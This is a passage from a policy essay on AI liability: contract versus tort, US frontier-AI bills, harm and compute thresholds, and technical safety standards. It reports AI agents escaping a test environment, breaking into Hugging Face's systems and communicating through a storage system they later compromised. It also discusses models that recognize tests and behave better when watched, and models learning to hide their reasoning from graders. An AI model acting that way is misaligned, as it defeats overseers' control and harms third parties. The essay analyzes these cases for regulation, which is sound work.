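The weak point is customers' lack of bargaining power. A reader of Ball's first essay argued that the average person often has no real choice about a contract and does not understand its risks. In his reply, also at Hyperdimensional, Ball said he was sympathetic to the problems with old-fashioned contracts. An AI negotiator could explain the risks to a customer, but if every developer with a capable agent insisted on a 12-month cap, even a skilled negotiator would have to accept it. The customer's negotiator might also run on a model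 made by the company it was negotiating with. The proposal therefore needs minimum terms, although Ball presents them as one option.

### When bargaining works and when it fails

The economist Ronald Coase made the classic argument for bargaining in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He considered a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbor's crops. He argued that if the two can bargain at no cost, they will reach the arrangement that produces the most value, whichever of them the law makes liable.

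The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer $100,000 a year and save the hospital $300,000 a year in expected losses. If the law makes the developer pay for those losses, the developer will install the safeguard. If the hospital must bear them, it can offer the developer $200,000 a year to install the safeguard, and both will be better off. The safeguard is installed either way, and the law affects only who pays. Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly, and that the legal rule can then change the outcome.

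The hospital and the developer can find each other, estimate the risk reasonably well and pay what they promise, but none of these conditions holds in a catastrophe.

**The victims are not parties to the contract.** Nobody knew before the water attack which residents would fall ill, and the developer could not have negotiated with everyone in the region. Ball's third-party clauses are meant to fill this gap. American contract law lets two parties make a promise that an outsider can enforce. OpenAI's consumer terms already include such a clause, but the outsiders it names are OpenAI's own affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors, who can rely on the terms' limits on liability.

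The developer and its customer have little reason to promise money to bystanders, because every dollar makes their own deal more expensive and bystanders offer nothing in return. The threat of a tort suit would give them a reason, but the shield removes that threat. The amount they promise would then depend almost entirely on the minimum that legislators set, so the bystanders' protection would come from regulation even though it appears in a contract.

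Sometimes there is no suitable contract to put the clause in. Someone who steals a model doesn't negotiate terms for using it, and no customer negotiated over the July 2026 test from which an OpenAI model escaped.

**Nobody can price the risk.** Ball himself says there are no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk, and that many discussions don't even define it. Suppose one customer's use of a model has a one in a billion chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1,000, which the developer could easily add to the price. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected harm is $100,000. AI actuaries would have no record of past catastrophes to help them tell these cases apart.

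Pricing by activity also misses risks that have little to do with the activity. A florist's use of a model may be harmless, but the florist's payments help fund the model's development, and attackers could steal the model and use it for something else. No sensible contract with the florist would include a charge for that risk.

**The developer may be unable to keep its promise.** One florist's mistakes are mostly independent of other customers' mistakes, so a developer can cover many florists and expect only a few claims each year. But a flaw in a widely used model could affect all of them together. If a developer promised $5 million of cover to each of 100,000 customers, it could owe $500 billion at once, more than three times Anthropic's total assets in June 2026. Customers with valid contracts would then compete with injured strangers for the developer's remaining assets. The developer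 would also have too little reason to prevent the disaster, just as it would under tort law.

### The bystander's objection

Even if a developer could find every potential victim, the terms they would accept would depend on the tort rule behind the contract, as a reader pointed out in reply to Ball's essay. Suppose tort law would entitle a resident to $50,000 if a careless developer's model made her ill. She would want a good price before giving up that right. If tort law gave her no such right, the developer could offer her nothing, and she would be no better off refusing. Contract therefore cannot settle who should bear the loss in the first place, because the terms of any bargain depend on the tort rule already in place.

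The critics accepted much of Ball's argument. The same reader agreed that contract could in principle replace malpractice and product liability claims between a developer and its customer. Another reader was content to let contracts handle harm to users but identified two cases they cannot handle. In the first, a system hurts a stranger in a way its user could not reasonably have foreseen. This reader would hold the developer liable, or in some cases a company that had modified the model. In the second, a user deliberately misuses the system and has no money to pay the victim. He found this case more complicated but thought the developer should bear some responsibility.

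Ball replied that AI safety advocates focus almost exclusively on third-party harm, while his essay was about the risks that ordinary businesses and their insurers already face. He conceded that catastrophes were an exception and that contract might also fail to deal with some smaller injuries to third parties, though he suspected these were relatively rare. In any case, he said, contract and tort are fully compatible.

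His defense works for the everyday risks he had in mind, but it does not help much with catastrophic harm, where one rare event can matter more than thousands of common ones. In the same discussion, Ball proposed limiting or eliminating most tort liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Whether contract and tort are compatible also depends on how far this liability shield extends. If it covered claims by strangers, a bystander could lose her right to sue because of a contract between two other parties.

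A drafter could avoid this by limiting the shield to claims between the developer and its customers. The florist and the hospital would still get negotiated terms, and strangers would keep whatever rights tort law or a hybrid regime gave them. This narrower version keeps most of the benefits Ball describes, although developers would get less in return for joining.

### Bills that would void liability limits

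Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley want to give developers less freedom to limit their liability by contract. They introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. According to a summary at Mondaq, the bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty, or strict liability.

Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act covers contracts between a developer and a deployer (a business that puts the AI system to use), and contracts that either makes with a consumer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, courts could not enforce language in these contracts that waives a right, rules out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm caused by an AI system.

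The bill would threaten several of these clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to take most disputes to private arbitration, and both restrict class actions. The $100 minimum in OpenAI's consumer terms would be hard to defend as a reasonable limit if a user suffered a serious injury. A 12-month cap between two large companies with good lawyers might survive. The bill's effect on indemnities is also uncertain, because a clause that makes the hospital reimburse OpenAI shifts liability to the hospital without obviously limiting it.

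The bill has not advanced. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) shows it in committee since the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's broader discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Blackburn released the draft on March 18, 2026, and had not formally introduced it by March 24. Under the draft, developers could face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to an injury, they would be jointly and severally liable, which generally lets the victim collect the full amount from either one. The draft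 would displace some state AI laws but leave much general state law in place.

Voiding unfair clauses would mainly help people who had signed them. The residents in the water attack never agreed to a cap, so striking it down would not increase what they could claim. Other parts of the bills could help them more. Under Blackburn's draft, for instance, victims of a hospital's AI agent could collect from the developer if the hospital ran out of money. The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer seek dismissal from a suit only if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's reach, so victims might still be able to sue the deployer if the developer was bankrupt. But neither rule would help if the harm exceeded what both companies could pay.

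A more recent bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers conduct closer to the water attack. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced it in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would be civilly and criminally liable for failing to adopt reasonable safeguards. Because this duty would be statutory, it would not depend on a contract with the victim. Courts would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

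## Decide which harms and which developers are covered

A hybrid regime would help the people who fell ill in the water attack only if its definition of catastrophic harm covered what happened to them. American legislators have been writing such definitions since 2024. Most appear in laws that require developers to publish safety information rather than in liability rules, but whoever drafts a hybrid regime is likely to copy them.

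California's SB 1047 was the first state or federal bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, but the governor vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats as a milder successor.

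New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act close to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois' SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they publish certain safety documents. The state senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, would let a judge block a model that posed an imminent danger, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

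| Bill | Deaths or serious injuries | Money | Named causes | Link between model and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million of damage, except for weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity | Caused or materially enabled |
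| California SB 53 (in force 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | Materially contributes |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | The same weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | Caused or materially enabled, with a stricter test if a person intervened |
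| New York RAISE Act, final version (in force 2027) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Same as SB 53 | Materially contributes |
| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed 2026) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in property | The same weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | Caused or materially enabled |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control | Foreseeable, imminent risk |

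California's SB 53 covers a harm only if it is large enough and comes from a cause the statute names. The list of risks in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* could be read as requiring only one of the two. If a model's bad medical advice killed 200 people, the harm would be large enough but not covered, because bad medical advice is not a named cause.

SB 53 treats 50 deaths or serious injuries like $1 billion of property damage, which implies roughly $20 million per person. SB 3444 implies roughly $10 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives no number for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to choose one.

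### What counts toward the total

SB 53 defines catastrophic *risk*, a foreseeable and material chance of harm, because it aims to make developers assess dangers in advance. SB 3444 defines critical *harm*, because its liability shield matters only after harm has occurred. A hybrid regime needs both kinds of definition, since its technical standard deals with risks and its liability rule deals with injuries. If the definitions don't match, a developer could gain legal protection for a kind of disaster it never had to prepare for.

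SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts only harm from "a single incident". If a runaway model committed 400 separate thefts of $5 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. SB 1047 would have added up the damage from a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. SB 53's narrower rule prevents the law from treating many everyday frauds as one catastrophe, but it could also split up losses caused by one flaw in one model. A drafter could instead have the law add up all losses that a single flaw causes within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

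Financial losses raise a similar problem. An early version of SB 53 counted damage to "rights in money or property," according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law's financial threshold counts only damage to or loss of property. Property includes intangible property, so deleted data may count, but the income that hotels lost in the water attack probably does not. A week-long failure of a country's payment systems might cost billions of dollars and still fall below the threshold. Businesses that lose only income would usually have no negligence claim either, so the hybrid regime would repeat a gap in tort law.

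Some limit on which financial losses count is necessary, though. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, excludes falls in share value. Otherwise, news of a minor accident could qualify as a catastrophe, because if a company worth $1.5 trillion lost 1% of its value, its shareholders would lose $15 billion.

### Misuse and first-party harm

Misuse harm is harm that a customer or third party does with a developer's model. First-party harm arises from the developer's own testing or internal use. A regime can cover either or both, and small differences in its wording can determine which it covers.

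The water attack is a misuse harm that made several hundred people ill. Even if more than 50 of them were seriously injured, SB 53's definition would probably not apply. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the gang was directing this attack. SB 3444 has a similar condition. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure, so the gang's involvement would not have mattered. The AEGIS draft may include an oversight condition like SB 53's. Baker Botts doesn't mention one, but Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft mirrors language in SB 53.

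The required link between model and harm matters as much for misuse. "Materially contribute" and "materially enable" are broad enough to cover a developer whose model gave a terrorist important help. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set three further conditions when a person's act came between the model and the harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, reasonable design or safety measures could have prevented or reduced it, and the person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.

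That last condition would exclude most catastrophic misuse. If releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use it to build a biological weapon, the attack is foreseeable and worth preventing, but not probable. New York removed the test from the final version.

Drafters must also decide whether to cover harm when the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. A developer could therefore have pointed to a smaller, uncovered model that gave the same answer. SB 53 closes this loophole by applying the exclusion only when the information is available from a source other than a foundation model.

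A regime that mainly gives developers relief from liability has more reason to cover misuse than first-party harm, because developers control their own tests but not their customers. Extending the relief to harm from those tests would remove some of the public's strongest negligence claims. Compulsory insurance should cover both kinds of harm, because victims need the money no matter who was using the model.

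### How to select developers

SB 53's legislative findings state the goal of following the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The bills pursue this goal in different ways. A common threshold is a total of 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model (its training compute).

| Bill or proposal | Which models | Which developers |
|---|---|---|
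| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost, or a large modification of such a model | Anyone who trains one |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Anyone who trains one, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million, or a smaller copy that cost more than $5 million | Those that have spent more than $100 million in total on training such models |
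| SB 3444 | More than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million | Anyone who trains one |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations | Those with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending |

**Training compute.** A developer can estimate compute before training, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the American thresholds to an executive order by President Biden. The weakness of compute thresholds is that they don't measure what a model can do. Suppose the compute needed to produce the same abilities halves each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and about 6 × 10^24 in four, which is below a threshold of 10^25.

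Anthropic (2026), which proposes the lower figure in its June framework, concedes that dangerous models may need less compute over time and suggests that a capability test may eventually be better. Such a test would measure the danger more directly, but a developer would learn whether it was covered only after building the model, and often from its own evaluation.

Developers can also get around the threshold through distillation, which means using a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York's 2025 version covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The final version has no such rule.

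**Training cost.** A cost threshold exempts small developers, but it also exempts more models as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 would have covered a model that took slightly more than 10^26 operations and cost $120 million to train. If prices then halved, an identical model would have cost $60 million and would not have been covered. SB 3444 avoids this by covering models that meet either the compute threshold or the cost threshold. But because that bill offers a shield from liability, its wider definition would protect more developers instead of imposing duties on them.

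New York replaced its compute-spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. Illinois legislators chose the same $500 million threshold in a separate bill on audits, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than compute, and California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid coverage by splitting itself up. But the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and a new laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors and train a frontier model before it has any. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover that laboratory.

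Using revenue to decide which developers are covered is a more serious problem in a liability regime, because the smallest companies are also the most likely to be judgment-proof. Exempting them from compulsory insurance would leave their victims to rely on tort law where it works worst. It is still reasonable to excuse small companies from writing long safety reports.

A regime could also cover **everything a large developer does**, whatever the size of the model, including distilled models, cheaper successors and systems the developer never releases. Anthropic's framework partly takes this approach by requiring regular reports on risk across a company's models, including substantially riskier ones used only internally. A firm-wide test would still miss a small company that produced one dangerous model.

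Open-weight models are difficult under every approach. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the model, and they may earn little revenue from a model they give away. SB 1047 tried to keep the original developer responsible for some modified copies. But read literally, it covered a fine-tuned (further trained) copy only if the extra training cost more than $10 million. If a terrorist group had removed a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, the bill would not have covered the resulting copy, though victims could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm.

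No fixed threshold will stay accurate for long. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law as hard to update. SB 1047 would have let an agency revise the compute threshold by regulation. According to CSIS, the European Union starts with a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The power to designate smaller models is the best way to cover later models that are cheaper to train, although it makes the law less predictable for their developers.

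### The incidents of 2026

The July 2026 escape happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards disabled to measure their full abilities. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

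The break-in fits two of SB 53's named causes, since the models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control, but the harm falls far short of the law's threshold. Baker Botts wrote in November that no incident disclosed by a leading AI laboratory had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the intrusions Anthropic disclosed and AI agents' access to a government Medicare portal do not qualify either. SB 1047's $500 million threshold would be easier to reach, but four copied repositories and a clean-up are very unlikely to have cost that much.

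All three were first-party harms. A regime that covered only misuse would leave them to tort law even if the damage had been a thousand times greater. Hugging Face would have a fairly strong negligence claim, because no criminal came between OpenAI's conduct and the break-in. It could also point out that OpenAI, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In May, agents used a software storage system to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage.

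SB 53 separately defines the incidents that a developer must report to the state, but that definition might not include this one either. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents deceived anyone. New York's 2025 version would have fitted better. It required no injury, and it covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave evidence of increased risk.

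### A high or low threshold

A high threshold keeps the technical standard short. Drafters can concentrate on a few dangers, such as biological weapons and escaped models, and need not decide how a chatbot should discuss medication or write advertisements. A high threshold also limits the damage a poor standard can do, because ordinary tort law still governs nearly every accident.

A high threshold leaves courts and insurers short of evidence. None of the incidents of 2026 would have triggered a liability rule with a $1 billion threshold, so courts would have learned nothing about whether the standard was adequate, and insurers would have had no claims to help them set prices. With a $10 million threshold, a regime would probably have more cases to learn from and more victims to compensate, but its standard would have to address many more kinds of harm. If compliance protected developers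 from lawsuits, a low threshold would also extend that protection to accidents they could easily afford to pay for.

A drafter could set separate thresholds, a high one for changing liability and a low one for reporting and investigating incidents. The low threshold would not require an injury, so OpenAI might have had to report the trouble with its storage system before the break-in. A reporting duty would not have helped if the company had failed to recognize the problem, so the standard would also need to require monitoring.

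Any threshold that changes liability also affects what people do near it. Suppose SB 3444 were law, and an AI agent acting alone did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer was careless but not reckless, and it had published the required documents. If the agent seriously injured 99 people and courts awarded each of them $5 million, the developer would owe $495 million. If the agent seriously injured one more person, the developer would owe nothing. The developer's lawyers would have a reason to argue that the accident was worse than it seemed, and its managers would have less reason to contain an accident near the threshold.

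If a regime instead imposed strict liability above the threshold, developers would try harder to keep an accident small, but they would also have more reason to hide injuries or dispute whether they were serious.

The drafter can avoid both sudden jumps by applying the special rule only to losses above the threshold. Under a shield that began at $1 billion, a careless developer that did $1.1 billion of damage would still owe the first $1 billion and be excused from only the last $100 million. This is simpler if the threshold is a sum of money, because with a threshold of 100 victims a court would have to decide which victims came after the first 100.

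## Write a technical standard for catastrophic risk

After deciding which developers the regime covers, a drafter must set out what those developers have to do. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) leaves much of this open. It states that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risks they can foresee, but it does not define that care. A hybrid regime has to define it, because compliance affects who pays for a catastrophe. Someone who examines a developer's records must be able to determine whether the developer met the standard.

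### The parts of a standard

A standard starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, with what resources and by what steps. For the water attack, the drafter might assume a gang of five ordinary programmers with three months and $100,000. If the drafter assumed a foreign intelligence service instead, the tests and defenses would have to be much tougher.

Capability tests then measure whether a model can supply what those attackers lack. Each test needs a trigger level, the result at which further duties begin. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimized the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of the company's leaders recommends the safeguards,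 and top management can reject the advice. An outsider could check whether a model had reached a trigger level, but OpenAI decides how much risk reduction is sufficient.

The safeguards might include those a court would consider after the water attack, such as refusals and account monitoring. But someone who steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without these safeguards, so a standard must separately require that the weights be secured.

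Incident reports show where the threat model was wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI called for countries to agree on severity levels and reporting thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if it fails. This is a good rule for a standard because a blocked attempt reveals the same tendency as a successful one.

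The last part of the standard is evidence that an outsider can check, and aviation offers a model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the DO-178C standard for aircraft software requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, which lets authorities audit it. The paper also warns that before the Fukushima disaster, Japanese nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while the formal procedures carried on as usual. A developer's records should therefore include both bad test results and what its staff did about them.

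Most large developers already accept this outline. The research organization METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. The harder disagreements are about where to set the triggers and what to do about open-weight models. Ball would encourage safeguards that include usage monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). He concedes that the developer of an open-weight model often cannot monitor its use and cannot stop anyone from removing its safeguards. A standard that required both for every model above a trigger would therefore prohibit the open release of those models, even if it never mentioned open release. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change.

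### Three ways to write a requirement

A drafter can write the same duty in very different forms. The clauses and figures below are illustrations.

| Form | Sample clause for attacks on water systems | How a developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Process rule | "The developer shall publish a plan for preventing its models from helping attackers disrupt water systems, and shall follow it." | It publishes no plan, or departs from the plan |
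| Performance rule | "Before release, ten programmers with no experience of industrial systems, each using the model for 200 hours, shall fail to disrupt any of five replica water systems." | The programmers disrupt one |
| Safety case | "Before release, the developer shall show, by a structured argument with evidence, that the release adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack on a water system." | A qualified reviewer finds that the argument or evidence falls short |

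A process rule is easy to check and works even when nobody knows the best safeguard. But the developer writes its own plan, and an ambitious plan is easier to break. A company that promised monthly tests but ran only ten in a year would fail, while a competitor that ran the single test it promised would pass.

A performance rule makes it clear whether a developer has complied and leaves the developer free to find the cheapest way to do so. But it covers only what the test covers. A model that was no help in attacking the five replicas might still help someone attack a sixth kind of system, and a developer that knew the replicas in advance could train its model to refuse to discuss just those five.

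*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, so if the evidence for one claim fails, a reviewer can see which part of the argument no longer holds. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that began assessing OpenAI's models in November 2026, is testing four such claims about whether models could secretly work against the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) lists them: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it.

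A safety case can address dangers that no standard test covers, but only if the developer thinks of them. thezvi worries about the habit of listing known risks, and doubts that completing all of OpenAI's proposed list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. After an accident, lawyers could also argue about whether the safety case was good enough, which is nearly the same argument they would have had about reasonable care in a negligence trial. A developer gains legal certainty only if a competent body accepts or rejects the safety case before any harm occurs.

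### What a developer could fail today

**SB 53** is mainly a process rule. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, weight security, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. It must also send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

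A developer fails if it leaves out one of the ten matters, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. It does not clearly fail by choosing a weak safeguard or a very high threshold. If its framework required extra protection only when a model could carry out an entire biological attack without human help, the developer could release a model that could do 90% of the work and still follow the framework. It must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it may disclose that they took no part. It may also redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it keeps the full text for five years. A hybrid regime would need to give someone access to that text.

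**The European code** goes further. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign must identify and analyze the largest risks, set criteria for accepting them, and use the results to decide whether to proceed. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market.

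A missing report is clearly a failure, but the quality of the safeguards is harder to judge because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. However, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories in many cases to "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company whose filters were much worse than its competitors' could therefore fail to comply even if it had followed its own plan. This makes the code a stronger basis for a hybrid regime than SB 53, although a reviewer would have to know what safeguards the competitors used. Georgetown University's CSET describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide.

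A drafter could copy the code's rule that a developer need not protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The code also provides that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so its drafters did not intend it as a full safe harbor.

**American federal work** has so far produced no standard that a developer could fail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish voluntary guidance. A draft called AI 800-2 describes good practice for automated benchmark tests of language models, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". CAISI also tests models itself, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek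 V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) lists technical standards for high-security AI data centers among the agency's tasks, and these could eventually supply the missing rule on weights. A statute could make the testing guidance binding, but a developer would then comply by running the tests properly, even if the results were alarming.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

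Some of the guidelines would translate easily into law. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should keep records of what AI agents do in storage that nobody can overwrite, and have a system that automatically pauses a run after a serious alert. An inspector could quickly check both, as well as whether the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approved a run. But OpenAI also recommends investing heavily in sandboxes (sealed environments for testing models) and monitoring with "high recall", meaning that it misses few violations. Both recommendations need a numerical threshold before anyone can judge whether a developer has met them.

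The guidelines do not cover deployment, so they would not have affected the water attack. They are much more relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Requiring this would make an excellent clause because whether a training cluster is connected is a yes-or-no question.

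### Where measurement runs out

A legal standard requires a yes or no answer from tests designed for research, and even a sound test leaves some doubt. Suppose extra duties begin when a model answers 50% of the questions in a dangerous subject correctly, and it scores 45% on a 100-question test. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so its true ability could be anywhere from 35% to 55%. With 1,000 questions, the range would narrow to between 42% and 48%, entirely below the 50% threshold. Developers often fail to quantify this uncertainty, one of the problems that NIST's AI 800-3 addresses, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

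A drafter can deal with sampling error by requiring the whole range to fall below the trigger. METR's specimen safety framework (2025) similarly includes "appropriate safety margins". The following problems are harder to solve.

**A test can be too easy.** METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. If a standard required extra safeguards at 40 hours, the test could not distinguish a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 200. Every model above 16 hours would then need the safeguards, including some harmless ones, if developers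 had to prove that a model was below 40 hours, but no model would need them if a regulator had to prove that it was above.

**A test can be wrong.** SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was a leading measure of coding ability until February 2026. OpenAI then recommended that developers stop using it, after finding that some problems had leaked into training data and some tests were flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, nobody could simply correct the old results.

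Researchers can switch to a better benchmark. If a statute had named SWE-bench Verified, however, developers would have had to keep running it until the legislature acted, and victims might have challenged the protection developers had gained from earlier scores. A standard should name the ability to be tested and let a technical body choose the test. It should also say that if the body withdraws a test, a developer keeps its protection for the period before the withdrawal, unless it knew the test was faulty.

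**A model can recognize the test.** A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or score lower on a capability test than it could. Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 trials. If the trials resemble real use, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate of dangerous behavior below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But if the model recognized 900 of the trials as tests, only the other 100 are good evidence, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. OpenAI proposes that developers track this awareness and set levels of it that would stop a run.

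A developer can check a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, for signs that it recognized a test. OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control what they write there, which suggests that this evidence is still useful. That could change, and OpenAI advises against letting automated graders see the reasoning during training, because a model could learn to hide what the graders punish. For legal purposes, a standard should disregard any test the model recognized. Otherwise, a company could gain protection from lawsuits for a model that behaved well only when it thought it was being watched.

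OpenAI has also suggested basing triggers on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. If the model gives probability *p* to each of the *N* words that come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight. Perplexity does not depend on a set of tasks that models might soon complete. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its own models' published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity could work as an early warning that a model needs closer testing, but it is too indirect to decide a lawsuit.

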